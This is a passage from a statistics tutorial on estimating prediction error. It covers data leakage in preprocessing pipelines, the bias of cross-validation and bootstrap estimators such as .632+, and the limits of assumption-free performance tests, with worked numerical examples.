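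Taking a logarithm or converting units uses only the record being transformed, so the result does not depend on the other patients in the data. But mean imputation estimates a mean, scaling estimates a mean and a standard deviation for each feature, and a feature filter estimates which features to keep. These estimates are parameters of the fitted model, just like regression coefficients.

The model is therefore a chain of functions. If the pipeline imputes missing values, takes logarithms and fits a tree, its prediction for a patient $x$ is

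$$\hat f(x) = \hat f_{\text{tree}}\big(f_{\log}(\hat f_{\text{impute}}(x))\big).$$

The hats mark the parts that the team estimates from data. In cross-validation, it has to estimate them again in every training split:

- Before splitting, the team can convert units, correct obvious typing errors, or add up a patient's symptom ratings.

- Inside each training split, it estimates imputation values, scaling factors, feature lists and limits for extreme values. It then applies them unchanged to the held-out fold, so a held-out patient with a missing cholesterol value gets the training patients' mean.

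- Some steps apply to the training records only. An example is oversampling, which copies records from the rarer class so that the algorithm pays more attention to them.

According to Sauer and colleagues, a step can safely be done before splitting only if it has no parameters and comes before the first step that has parameters. The logarithm in the example has no parameters but fails the second condition, because its input already contains the imputed mean. The clinic later has to use the mean that the team computed. If it recomputed the mean from its new patients, it would no longer be using the model that the team tested.

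### Tuning by hand on palliative-care data

Sauer and colleagues measured how much different modeling habits inflate performance estimates, using data from COMPANION, a German study that tried to predict the daily cost of palliative care. They used 1,449 records from home care, each describing one phase of a patient's care with six features, such as age and a symptom score. COMPANION never found a model that predicted well enough, so a high score on these data suggests that the estimate is inflated.

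They split the records in half 50 times. On one half (724 records, or a random 362 of them) they built and evaluated a decision tree, as a team with no other data would. They then scored the same tree on the other half. There were five preprocessing choices, such as how to combine 17 symptom ratings and which cost outliers to drop, and two settings of the tree algorithm. The study compared five ways of making these choices:

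- No tuning, with default values throughout.

- A manual search that changes one preprocessing choice at a time and keeps whatever gives the lowest error on the training data. It tries 16 configurations.

- An automated search over the two algorithm settings, which scores 60 random configurations by ten-fold cross-validation.

- A combination, which runs that automated search again for each step of the manual one.

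- An automated search over all seven choices, with 210 random configurations and ten-fold cross-validation.

The table gives the median optimism in $R^2$ when the team reports the score on its own training data. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average cost. The first three rows are for the smaller sample and a standard tree algorithm, and the last row gives the highest value in any setting.

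| How the team made its choices | Optimism in $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.184 |
| Manual search over preprocessing | 0.253 |
| Manual and automated search combined | 0.117 |
| Either fully automated search | at most 0.035 |

On new data, no procedure had a median $R^2$ above 0.074. Yet the manual search produced median training scores of 0.234 and 0.176 at the two sample sizes, similar to the 0.27 and 0.17 reported for British and Australian models that experts generally considered viable. Most of the gap between training scores and scores on new data came from scoring a tree on the data used to fit it, since even the untuned tree had a gap of 0.184. The manual search added about 0.07 to that gap.

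Ten-fold cross-validation was much more accurate. Without tuning, it was pessimistic by at least 0.059 because it trains each model on only part of the data. Tuning brought the bias closer to zero, and the largest optimism in any setting was 0.018. Reporting an ordinary cross-validation score after tuning the preprocessing would have done little harm here. Sauer and colleagues still advise against it, because nobody can know in advance whether the harm will be small.

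When they measured performance by the typical size of the error in cost, cross-validation estimates looked optimistic even without tuning. They attribute this to clusters of related records, which their random splits had spread across the training and test data.

### Choosing features before cross-validation

Cross-validation can fail completely if a researcher first selects features using all the data. Suppose a data set has 50 patients, half of them with a disease, and 5,000 gene measurements for each patient that are pure noise, so any classifier has a true error rate of 50%. The researcher picks the 100 genes most correlated with the diagnosis across all 50 patients, then cross-validates a classifier on those 100. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman simulated this 50 times in *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), using a classifier that copies the diagnosis of the most similar training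 patient, and got an average cross-validation error of 3%. A short program in *wrong cv* (shiina18, 2019) reruns the example.

With 50 patients, the correlation between a noise gene and the diagnosis has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{49} \approx 0.14$. The 100 genes most strongly correlated with the diagnosis, out of 5,000, are the most extreme 2%, so their correlations average about 0.38 in absolute value. For two classes of equal size, a correlation of $r$ puts the class averages $2r$ standard deviations apart, which is 0.76 here. Over 100 such genes, the distance between the centres of the two classes is about $\sqrt{100} \times 0.76 = 7.6$ standard deviations, enough to separate them almost perfectly.

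The held-out patients helped create these gaps, because the researcher used their diagnoses to choose the genes. Their values therefore lean towards the right class. New patients' values have no such lean, so the classifier does no better than chance on them. If the researcher had chosen the genes again in each split, using only the training patients, the estimate would have been close to 50%.

More patients make the chance correlations smaller. Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe the same mistake with 200 patients and the 20 most significant of 1,000 genes. If those genes were all noise, the same calculation would put the class centres about 1.7 standard deviations apart, and the apparent error would be roughly 20%. A reader is more likely to believe that figure than 3%.

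Ambroise and McLachlan showed in 2002 that real gene studies had this problem. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a chapter of an online textbook, summarizes their results. The data sets had fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 genes, and the procedure repeatedly dropped the least useful genes. Leave-one-out cross-validation gave error rates very close to zero, but the error was 15% to 20% higher on samples held out from the whole procedure. In the data set with the most genes per sample, the leave-one-out error could reach zero even after they scrambled the diagnoses.

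Four years after the warning, *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* listed nine publications that still had the bias.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman make one exception, allowing researchers to screen features before splitting if the screening ignores the outcome, for example by keeping the 1,000 genes that vary most. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) disputes this. The held-out patients still influence which genes are kept, so the procedure being tested differs slightly from the one applied to new patients. Screening inside each split avoids this influence and usually takes little extra work.

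A researcher who also wants to know which genes matter cannot rely on ordinary p-values, because they do not account for the selection. In *Statistical Test for Feature Selection Pipelines by Selective Inference*, Shiraishi, Matsukawa and colleagues (2024) derive linear-model p-values that account for imputation, outlier removal and selection together.

### How much different leaks inflate scores

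Roth measured many kinds of leakage on 2,047 tabular data sets with two classes. The median data set had 1,901 records and 18 features. For each data set, Roth compared the c-statistic from a correct five-fold cross-validation with the c-statistic from a version with one deliberate mistake. Some experiments used only the data sets to which the mistake could apply.

| Mistake | Average change in c-statistic |
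|---|---|
| Scaling on all records | 0.000 |
| Scaling, encoding and combining features on all records | −0.007 |
| Selecting features on all records, with fewer features than records | +0.001 |
| Selecting features on all records, with more than one feature per ten records | +0.018 |
| Using test records to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Target encoding on all records | +0.021 |
| Random splits of time-ordered records | +0.023 |
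| Keeping the best of ten configurations by test score | +0.040 |
| Oversampling before splitting, 2,000 records | +0.069 |
| Oversampling before splitting, 50 records | +0.247 |

Textbooks warn most about scaling on all the data, in Roth's view, but that mistake hardly matters here. In the hospital's data, a feature's average over all 1,000 patients would typically differ from its average over 800 of them by less than 2% of a standard deviation, and neither average uses the diagnoses. Target encoding does use them. It replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the share of patients in it who are sick, so encoding before the split lets a held-out patient's diagnosis affect that patient's own features. Oversampling before the split puts copies of the same patient on both sides, and a flexible model can memorize them.

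The +0.040 effect of choosing by test score calls for more caution, because Roth compared the best-scoring of ten configurations with one picked at random, and the best-scoring one is usually truly better as well as lucky. Roth estimates that luck accounts for about 90% of the effect near the median sample size and only about 10% at 10,000 records. That estimate treats the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds as pure luck, and Roth's two experiments on seeds found different average gains, 0.045 in one and 0.016 in the other, which used random forests.

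The comparison is also flawed because the two workflows must differ in something besides the peeking. With a single configuration there is nothing to choose from, so the average difference between them should be zero. Roth found −0.021, about 25 standard errors below zero, and attributes it to noise, but noise cannot explain so large an average over 2,047 data sets. The broad contrast between scaling and oversampling is large enough to hold despite this flaw, but the exact ranking of the selection mistakes is uncertain.

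The figure for time-ordered data is even less certain. It comes from 14 data sets, only 57% of which showed any inflation. For credit card fraud, the effect was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 records but 0.013 in the full data set.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected published papers with results affected by leakage. Roth reports that their 2023 survey found 294 such papers in 17 fields, and that the count had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024. The problem is therefore widespread, but these counts don't measure how far off a typical score was. Roth's averages come mostly from clean public benchmarks with far more records than features. A gene study with 50 patients differs greatly from the median data set in that collection, so the +0.018 result (up to +0.10 on individual data sets) is more relevant to it.

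The survey also covers leakage from features that would not be available when the model makes its prediction, a type of leak that Roth did not test. For example, if the hospital's records include a prescription for heart medication, the model may predict heart disease extremely well, because doctors write that prescription after the diagnosis. Refitting the pipeline in every fold does not prevent this leak, so someone has to know what each column means and when the hospital recorded it.

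### Defensible choices that change the result

Two teams can both avoid data leakage and still get different results because they build their pipelines differently. Suppose the hospital has three reasonable ways to fill in missing values, two ways to scale, three rules for outliers, four feature lists and two ways to handle unequal class sizes. These choices give $3 \times 2 \times 3 \times 4 \times 2 = 144$ possible pipelines. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all of them and report the distribution of results.

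Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *AI for Science Should Treat Measurement-to-Dataset Pipelines as Inference Components*, did this on a much larger scale with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. They combined 864 ways of cleaning the signal, drawn from the literature, with 284 ways of measuring how strongly two channels are connected, giving 245,376 configurations. They used each one to test whether people with major depression differ from healthy people in the symmetry between the two halves of the brain. Many configurations gave a significant difference in at least one of two data sets, but only one gave a significant difference in both, with the same direction and relative ordering of the effects.

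Zhan and colleagues read this result as evidence that conclusions depend on the pipeline. It would also be expected if the two groups did not differ, because there would be no stable effect for any pipeline to detect. The experiment does show that a significant result from one defensible pipeline on one data set is weak evidence. It doesn't measure how much prediction scores vary, because it tested group differences rather than predictions.

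A confidence interval for one pipeline does not include this variation. Let $R_p$ be the true error of the model from pipeline $p$, and suppose these errors have a standard deviation of $s = 2$ points across the 144 pipelines. With 200 test patients, the interval for one model is about plus or minus 5.5 points. With 20,000, it shrinks to about plus or minus 0.55 points, but the standard deviation across pipelines is still 2 points.

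The spread in a multiverse plot is also the wrong correction, because it includes the evaluation noise that the scores don't share. With noise of 2.8 points correlated at 0.8, as in the earlier example of 100 configurations, the plot would show a standard deviation of about 2.4 points instead of 2. To estimate $s$, the team has to subtract that noise.

### Prompts, answer extraction and scaffolds

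Testing a language model also requires a pipeline. Someone writes the prompt, decides how many worked examples to include, and programs a rule that finds the answer in the model's text. Suppose a model gets 400 of 500 multiple-choice questions right, but writes 25 of those answers in a format that only a lenient program recognizes. A strict program reports 75% and the lenient one 80%. The 95% interval around the strict score, 71.2% to 78.8%, excludes the lenient score, although both scores come from the same answers.

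The strict rule can be appropriate, depending on what the test is for. A badly formatted answer is a failure if another program has to read it, but probably not if the test is meant to measure knowledge of chemistry. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing which rule favours which model.

Prompt wording is easier to treat as random, since many wordings are equally reasonable. If the model's true score varies between wordings with standard deviation $\tau$, and the evaluator draws $m$ wordings at random and assigns each of $n$ questions to one of them in equal numbers, the variance of the average score is roughly

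$$\frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

With $\tau = 3$ points, 500 questions and a success rate of 80%, the standard error for one wording is 3.5 points, but the usual formula gives only 1.8. Spreading the same 500 answers over ten wordings reduces the standard error to 2.0 points with almost no extra computation.

Scaffolds are harder to vary because each takes work to build, and the leaderboards that Hardy and colleagues studied had tested each model with only a few. A common scaffold gives every model the same conditions, though it may suit some models better than others. When developers use their own scaffolds, the score reflects the best system each could build and favors those who spent more effort on tuning. Scores from the two approaches measure different things and aren't interchangeable.

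### Fixing, reporting or averaging the options

Fixing one pipeline in advance is the solution that takes the least work. It rules out a hidden search over pipelines, and if a whole field uses the same pipeline, its results are comparable. Sauer and colleagues suggest registering the entire development process beforehand and reporting every step in text and code. Zhan and colleagues object that a standard pipeline only hides the other reasonable choices. A conclusion may then depend on a default that nobody has tested under other conditions.

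Reporting every option makes that dependence visible, but a doctor can't tell from a plot of 144 results which error rate to expect. Zhan and colleagues point out that listing the results doesn't provide a rule for combining them. They propose that each field specify its acceptable pipelines in a form software can run, score them by how stable their conclusions are across data sets, and include the remaining uncertainty in the reported result. They answer critics who call this impractical by arguing that automated searches can work within a fixed budget and that later studies can reuse the results.

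The average of the scores depends on which pipelines are on the list. If the hospital's list had nine pipelines that remove outliers and one that doesn't, outlier removal would dominate the average only because someone thought of more variants of it. The team could instead average the predictions by taking the mean of the 144 models' predicted risks for each patient. This produces one new model, which the team can test on new patients like any other.

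The dispute is less serious for prediction, because data from new patients can show which pipeline works better. The hospital can tune its preprocessing, or average over several versions, as long as it evaluates the whole procedure. Researchers can't test a claim about how depression affects the brain in this way, because they can't observe the true difference and check the pipelines against it. They therefore seem to need to show whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. The same applies to a claim that one algorithm is better than another, if a different way of filling in missing values might reverse the ranking.

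## What hold-out, cross-validation and the bootstrap estimate

A team has to estimate its pipeline's error from a limited number of records. Hold-out, cross-validation and the bootstrap have different targets for this estimate. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, described cross-validation as nearly unbiased, but an estimate can be unbiased only for a particular target.

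### Unbiased for which model?

Let $T$ be the training part of a hold-out split, with $m$ of the $n$ records. After the team fits a model to $T$, the loss on each test record has mean $\mathrm{Err}(T)$, and so does the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R_{\text{hold-out}} \mid T\big] = \mathrm{Err}(T).$$

Hold-out is unbiased for the conditional error of the model it scores, for any learning algorithm and any size of test set, as long as the test records had no influence on the model. Averaged over training sets, it is also unbiased for $\mathrm{Err}_m$, the expected error at training size $m$. It is not unbiased for the error of the model refitted on all $n$ records. That model is usually better, and Bates and colleagues point out that refitting adds variation that the hold-out estimate doesn't reflect.

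K-fold cross-validation scores $K$ different models. Let $D_{-k}$ be the data without fold $k$. The K-fold test error is the average conditional error of those models:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\text{K-fold}}(D) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Err}(D_{-k}).$$

The argument for hold-out applies to each fold separately, so the difference between the cross-validation estimate and the K-fold test error averages zero over repeated data sets. The K-fold test error is random because the fitted models depend on the data. Its mean is the expected error at the smaller training size, $\mathrm{Err}_{n(K-1)/K}$, so cross-validation is an unbiased estimator of this expected error.

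Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues call the K-fold test error, which is the average error of the $K$ models fitted during cross-validation, a proxy quantity. Practitioners deploy the final model rather than these $K$ models, but proving that an interval covers the final model's error is harder than proving that it covers the K-fold test error.

### How pessimistic cross-validation is

The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) explains that cross-validation usually overestimates the error of a model trained on the full dataset, because accuracy generally improves with more training data. The size of the overestimate depends on the slope of the error curve. Suppose that the expected error is $\mathrm{Err}_n = 0.10 + 1/\sqrt{n}$ and the team has 100 records.

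| Method | Records per training set | Average estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| True expected error at full size | 100 | 20.0% | – |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 20.05% | 0.05 points |
| 10-fold | 90 | 20.5% | 0.5 points |
| 5-fold | 80 | 21.2% | 1.2 points |
| 2-fold | 50 | 24.1% | 4.1 points |

An error rate of 20% on 100 records has a binomial standard error of 4 percentage points. The bias of ten-fold cross-validation is small compared with that, but the bias of two-fold cross-validation is just as large. With 10,000 records, the bias of five-fold cross-validation falls to 0.12 points and the standard error to 0.31 points, but the bias rises from 0.3 to 0.4 standard errors.

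Many simple models have a curve that flattens faster. For least-squares regression with $p$ normally distributed features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{Err}_n = \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n-p-1}\right).$$

If the number of features $p$ stays fixed, the K-fold bias is about $\sigma^2 p / ((K-1)n)$, which soon becomes negligible as $n$ grows. If $p$ grows with the data, so that $p = n/5$, the ten-fold bias approaches $0.036\,\sigma^2$ instead of zero. Bates and colleagues distinguish these two cases from a third, sparse regression, which keeps only a few of many features. Sparse methods can behave very differently on slightly smaller samples, so the bias may be appreciable. In all three cases, using more folds as $n$ grows reduces the bias.

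Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, derive the size of these biases for a broad class of models. If a model's predictions approach their large-sample limit at the rate $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ at most 1/2, then under smoothness and stability conditions K-fold cross-validation has a pessimistic bias of order $n^{-2\gamma}$, while the bias of leave-one-out shrinks faster than $1/n$. The curve in the table corresponds to $\gamma = 1/4$, where K-fold bias and noise shrink equally fast. For models whose predictions converge more slowly, the K-fold bias eventually exceeds the noise.

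More surprisingly, they find that the bias of the plain training error is never of a larger order than that of K-fold cross-validation. In an experiment with random forests, the training error had less bias than two-fold or five-fold cross-validation in large samples. But each tree used only about $n^{0.4}$ of the $n$ records, or 40 out of 10,000, so the forest could hardly memorize its data. The result also excludes methods whose predictions don't stabilize as the sample grows, such as copying the outcome of the most similar training record, which gives zero training error at any sample size. An analyst who doesn't know how strongly a model overfits should therefore still prefer cross-validation.

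### Stable algorithms and a debiased estimate

Without a formula for the error curve, the K-fold bias is still bounded if the algorithm is stable. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, assume that removing one of $i$ training records changes the loss on any new record by at most $C/i$. Removing a whole fold, one record after another, then changes it by at most

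$$\sum_{i=n(K-1)/K+1}^{n}\frac{C}{i} \;\le\; C\log\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

This is $0.11\,C$ for ten folds and $0.22\,C$ for five. The bound has no $n$ in it, so it doesn't shrink as the data grow.

To find out whether a better proof could remove this constant, Aghbalou and colleagues constructed a regression problem with losses between 0 and $M$ and a stable learner with $C = 2$. For any $n$ up to $e^M$, the expected distance between the K-fold estimate and the final model's conditional error lies between

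$$2\log\frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad 2\log\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

With $M = 10$ and five folds, the estimate is off by at least 0.40 at every sample size up to about 22,000.

The construction uses a penalty on large coefficients that weakens as $n$ grows, so that the $i$-th record lowers the loss by roughly $2/i$. The error then falls by about the same amount every time the data grow by a quarter, so a model trained without a fifth of the records is always behind by that amount. A bounded loss can't keep falling this way, which is why the result covers only sample sizes up to $e^M$. The result rules out a guarantee that shrinks with $n$ and holds for all stable algorithms and all distributions, but it doesn't prove that K-fold fails in the limit on any fixed problem. To get a failure at every sample size, the same paper has to weaken the stability condition to $\log(n)/n$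 and let the bound on the loss grow with $\log n$.

Burman proposed a correction in 1989 that removes most of this bias. It starts from the training error of the full model and adds an estimate of its optimism, which comes from the fold models:

$$\hat R_{\text{corr}} = \hat R_{\text{train}}(D) + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\hat R_{\text{held-out}}(D_{-k}) - \hat R_{\text{train}}(D_{-k})\Big).$$

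Suppose the fold models in five-fold cross-validation have an average error of 12% on their training records and 21.2% on the held-out fold, and the full model has a training error of 12.6%. The corrected estimate is $12.6 + 0.8 \times 9.2 \approx 20.0\%$. Aghbalou and colleagues prove that, for a bounded loss and stability of order $1/n$, the error of this estimate is with high probability of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it approaches zero as $n$ grows.

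They also used it to choose the penalty of support vector machines on eight small data sets, with three, four and five folds. The corrected version selected a model with a lower test error every time, although most of the differences were smaller than the reported standard deviations.

The correction takes almost no extra computation, because the team fits the full model anyway, but it needs a stable algorithm. For example, if the labels are random and the model copies the label of the nearest record, plain cross-validation correctly estimates the error at about 50%. The training errors are all zero, however, so the corrected five-fold estimate is $0.8 \times 50 = 40\%$.

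### The bootstrap and the number 0.632

The number 0.632 comes from the probability $(1-1/n)^n$ that a bootstrap sample misses a given record. The logarithm of this probability is

$$n\log\left(1-\frac1n\right) = -1 - \frac{1}{2n} - \dots \;\to\; -1,$$

so the probability tends to $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$. A sample therefore contains on average a share of $1 - 0.368 = 0.632$ of the distinct records.

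The out-of-bag error is the average loss on the records that each bootstrap sample missed. It is pessimistic for the same reason as cross-validation. On the error curve above, 63 distinct records out of 100 would give an error of 22.6%. Duplicates can increase this pessimism, because a record drawn three times has three times the influence on the fit. If record $i$ appears $w_i$ times, a common formula for the effective sample size is $n^2/\sum_i w_i^2$. The average of $w_i^2$ is about 2, so the effective size is only about $n/2$ and the error rises to 24.1%, as in two-fold cross-validation. Duplicates affect a regression model but not the nearest-record rule. *What is the distribution of the number of unique original items* (2016) concludes that the right correction depends on the problem and that nobody can know it in advance.

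Efron's .632 estimator uses one fixed correction. Let $\overline{\mathrm{err}}$ be the training error of the full model, $\hat\varepsilon$ the out-of-bag error, and $\omega$ the true optimism of the training error. In the account of *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026), the argument is that the gap $\hat\varepsilon - \overline{\mathrm{err}}$ is too large by a factor of about $1/0.632$. Multiplying the gap by 0.632 gives an estimate of $\omega$, and adding that to the training error gives

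$$\hat R_{.632} = \overline{\mathrm{err}} + 0.632\,(\hat\varepsilon - \overline{\mathrm{err}}) = 0.368\,\overline{\mathrm{err}} + 0.632\,\hat\varepsilon.$$

The .632 factor is a heuristic, but the formulas in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (Park and Lee, 2026) can be used to check it in a special case. For the Brier score of a logistic regression with uninformative features and many more records than features, the gap between the out-of-bag and training errors is 1.5 times the true optimism, close to the assumed 1.58 (1/.632). The .632 estimate is slightly optimistic in this case, but its bias is only about a tenth as large as that of the out-of-bag error.

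The .632 estimate is too low for models that overfit heavily. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) repeats an example by Breiman and colleagues in which the nearest-record rule is applied to data with random labels. The training error is 0 and the out-of-bag error is 50%, so the .632 estimate is 31.6%, although no rule can do better than 50%.

Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, fixed this by letting the weight depend on the amount of overfitting. They define the no-information rate $\hat\gamma$ as the error the model would have if features and outcomes were unrelated, and estimate it by pairing every prediction with every outcome. The relative overfitting rate and the new weight are

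$$\hat R = \frac{\hat\varepsilon - \overline{\mathrm{err}}}{\hat\gamma - \overline{\mathrm{err}}}, \qquad \hat w = \frac{0.632}{1 - 0.368\,\hat R},$$

and the .632+ estimate is $(1-\hat w)\,\overline{\mathrm{err}} + \hat w\,\hat\varepsilon$. Without overfitting $\hat R$ is 0 and the weight is 0.632. With random labels and the nearest-record rule $\hat R$ is 1, so the weight is also 1 and the estimate is the correct 50%. As *Confidence intervals of prediction accuracy measures for multivariable prediction models* (2020) describes it, the estimate moves from the .632 rule towards the out-of-bag error as overfitting increases.

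For a case in between, suppose that 30% of the hospital's patients have heart disease and that a flexible model predicts disease for 30% of them. The no-information rate is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 42\%$. With a training error of 5% and an out-of-bag error of 24%, the .632 estimate is 17.0%. The overfitting rate is 0.51, the weight rises to 0.78, and the .632+ estimate is 19.8%. Efron and Tibshirani found that their .632+ rule clearly outperformed cross-validation across 24 simulation experiments, mainly because averaging over many bootstrap samples makes the estimate less variable.

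Medical researchers often use a different bootstrap method, Harrell's optimism correction. They refit the model on each bootstrap sample, subtract its performance on the original records from its performance on the sample, and use the average difference to correct the full model's apparent performance. Park and Lee prove that for logistic regression with many normally distributed features, this method can have a bias that neither more data nor more resamples will remove. They calculated the bias for 38 settings with between 2 and 20 features per 100 patients. The corrected c-statistic was too high in all of them, by up to 0.101. The bias in the Brier score was less than 5% of the score's true value.

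Park and Lee give two reasons. First, a bootstrap sample has fewer distinct patients per feature than the original data, so models refitted to it overfit more than the original model. Second, about 63% of the original patients are also in the bootstrap sample, so the original data are not an independent test set. Cross-validation tests each model on patients left out of its training set, and its only remaining bias in this setting comes from the smaller training sets. With many features per patient, cross-validation with ten or more folds therefore seems safer.

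### Does cross-validation track the model at hand?

Even without bias from the training size, a cross-validation estimate of error may be a poor guide to the error of the particular model a team has fitted. Some data sets produce unusually good or bad models, and ideally the estimate would be lower for the good ones.

Theorem 1 of Bates and colleagues shows that in one classical case there is no such relationship. The outcomes follow a linear model, $y_i = x_i^\top\theta + \epsilon_i$, with independent normal noise of constant variance. The team fits the coefficients by least squares and measures squared error. Then, given the features $X$, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's conditional error:

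$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} \perp \mathrm{Err}(D) \mid X.$$

The proof has three steps:

1. Add any linear function of the features, $x_i^\top\kappa$, to every outcome. Least squares adds $\kappa$ to the coefficients in every fold, so each prediction moves by as much as its outcome, and the held-out errors stay the same. Choosing $\kappa = -\hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ are the full model's coefficients, replaces the outcomes with the full model's residuals. The cross-validation estimate is therefore a function of the residuals and the features alone.

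2. The conditional error depends on the data only through $\hat\theta$, because the coefficients determine every future prediction.

3. In a linear model with normal noise, the coefficients and the residuals are independent given the features. This is a standard result that also underlies the t-test.

Bates and colleagues restate the theorem with two data sets that have the same features but separate noise in the outcomes. Cross-validation on the second data set estimates the error of the model fitted to the first just as well as cross-validation on the first does.

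The theorem conditions on the features, which could still link the estimate to the conditional error. Theorem 2 closes this gap for normally distributed features when $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion. The variance of the conditional error that comes from the outcomes is of order $1/n$, and the part that comes from the features is only of order $1/n^2$. The correlation between estimate and conditional error therefore tends to zero, and the mean squared error splits into three parts:

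$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} - \mathrm{Err}(D))^2\big] \approx \text{bias}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Err}(D)).$$

If the target is the expected error, the last part disappears. In this sense, cross-validation estimates the quality of the learning algorithm more precisely than that of the model.

Cross-validation can be almost as accurate for the conditional error as for the expected error. Bates and colleagues simulated 100 records with 20 features. With a noise variance of 1, standard formulas for this model give an expected error of 1.25, a conditional error with a standard deviation of about 0.09, and a cross-validation estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The estimate is then typically off by about 0.20 from the expected error and 0.22 from the conditional error. The team can use cross-validation to get a reasonable idea of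 how good the fitted model is, but not to tell whether this model turned out better or worse than usual.

### Beyond least squares

The proof uses only the first step's invariance, so the theorem also holds for leave-one-out, hold-out and bootstrap estimates of a least-squares model's error. It holds for Mallows's $C_p$ as well, which adds a penalty of $2p\hat\sigma^2/n$ to the training error. It doesn't cover classifiers, random forests or ridge regression, whose penalty on large coefficients breaks the invariance. The evidence for these methods is empirical. Bates and colleagues cite studies going back to 1995 that found only a weak correlation between cross-validation estimates and conditional errors.

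Park and Lee cite a proof that leave-one-out cross-validation is consistent for the conditional error of least-squares and ridge models, even with many features. This does not show that the estimate follows the fluctuations of the conditional error. Consistency only means that the difference between the two goes to zero as $n$ grows. Since the conditional error itself settles down as $n$ grows, an estimate can come arbitrarily close to it without following its fluctuations.

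Park and Lee's method for logistic regression adjusts the scores of a single fitted model, without resampling. Some of the random errors in the fitted coefficients affect the method's estimate and the conditional error equally, so they cancel in the difference between the two. This suggests that outside least squares an estimate can partly track the conditional error, and that the exact independence probably holds only in the linear case.

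For many learners, the difference between conditional and expected error hardly matters. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues consider it negligible for confidence intervals when the learner's error approaches its limit faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Both errors then differ from the limit, and so from each other, by less than the noise in any estimate from $n$ records. Bates and colleagues agree that this happens in linear regression with a fixed number of features. With 1,000 records and five features, the same formulas as before give a standard deviation of about 0.003 for the conditional error and 0.045 for the estimate. The two views therefore describe different situations, since in linear regression the distinction remains when there are few records per feature and fades as that number grows.

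### An estimator for one model

A team that needs the error of one particular model can test that model on held-out records. This estimates the right quantity, but the estimate is noisy if the test set is small. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, reduce the noise by also using information from other splits.

They train the model of interest on one part of the data and test it on the rest, then repeat this with about 40 other random splits. They treat the true errors of all these models as draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If $\hat R_0$ is the hold-out estimate for the model of interest, $\sigma_0^2$ its sampling variance, and $\hat\mu$ the average over all splits, the simpler of their two estimators is

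$$\hat R_{\text{EB}} = \frac{\hat R_0/\sigma_0^2 + \hat\mu/\tau^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\tau^2}.$$

Suppose the hospital's model has a hold-out error of 20% with a standard error of 2.8 points, and the average error over other splits is 22%. If the models' true errors vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the combined estimate is 21.6%. With a larger test set, it would be closer to 20%.

Pan and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, with random forests and 300 records. The ordinary cross-validation average was more accurate than hold-out when the validation set was small, but hold-out tended to be better when it was large. The new estimators did about as well as the better of the two. With 80 training and 220 validation records, the true squared error was 17,665. The new estimators had mean absolute errors of 1,925 and 1,940, only about 5% lower than the 2,050 for hold-out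 and 2,040 for cross-validation.

The method evaluates the model from one split, for which independent test records exist, so it doesn't get around the theorem of Bates and colleagues. If the team refits on all 300 records, no independent records are left to test the new model.

### What no test can establish about an algorithm

The expected error is hard to estimate from a single data set because a team sees how the algorithm does on only a few overlapping training sets and has to infer how it would do on others. Luo and Barber (2024) prove in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that the team can conclude little without further assumptions.

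They consider tests that treat the algorithm as a black box. Such a test may run the algorithm any number of times, on real or artificial data, but may not use knowledge of how it works. From $N$ records, the test should decide whether the algorithm's expected error at training size $n$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The probability of wrongly declaring the error below $\tau$ must be at most $\alpha$ for every algorithm and every distribution.

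If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, the test has no power at all: the chance of recognizing a truly good algorithm is also at most $\alpha$. For a bounded loss, let $R$ be the true expected error and $R_{\max}$ the largest error any model could have. Apart from a small adjustment to $\tau$, the power is at most

$$\alpha\left(1 + \frac{\tau - R}{R_{\max} - \tau}\right)^{N/n}.$$

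Suppose the hospital wants to show at the 5% level that its procedure has an expected error below 25% when it trains on 800 patients, and that the true value is 20%. With 1,000 patients and $R_{\max} = 1$, the chance of success is less than 6%. The hospital would need at least 34,000 patients for an 80% chance. In Luo and Barber's example, the algorithm has to beat random guessing on two equally common classes, and the data contain only one more record than the training size. Even a perfect algorithm passes this test with a probability of only about $2\alpha$.

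The formula can be explained with an algorithm that has a hidden flaw. The algorithm normally returns a model with a 20% error, but if its training data contain a certain rare kind of patient, it returns a model that is always wrong. If this happens for one training set in 16, the expected error is 25%. But there is a 92% chance that the hospital's 1,000 records contain no such patient. The flawed algorithm then gives the same results as a sound one, so a test that rarely approves the flawed algorithm must also rarely approve the sound one.

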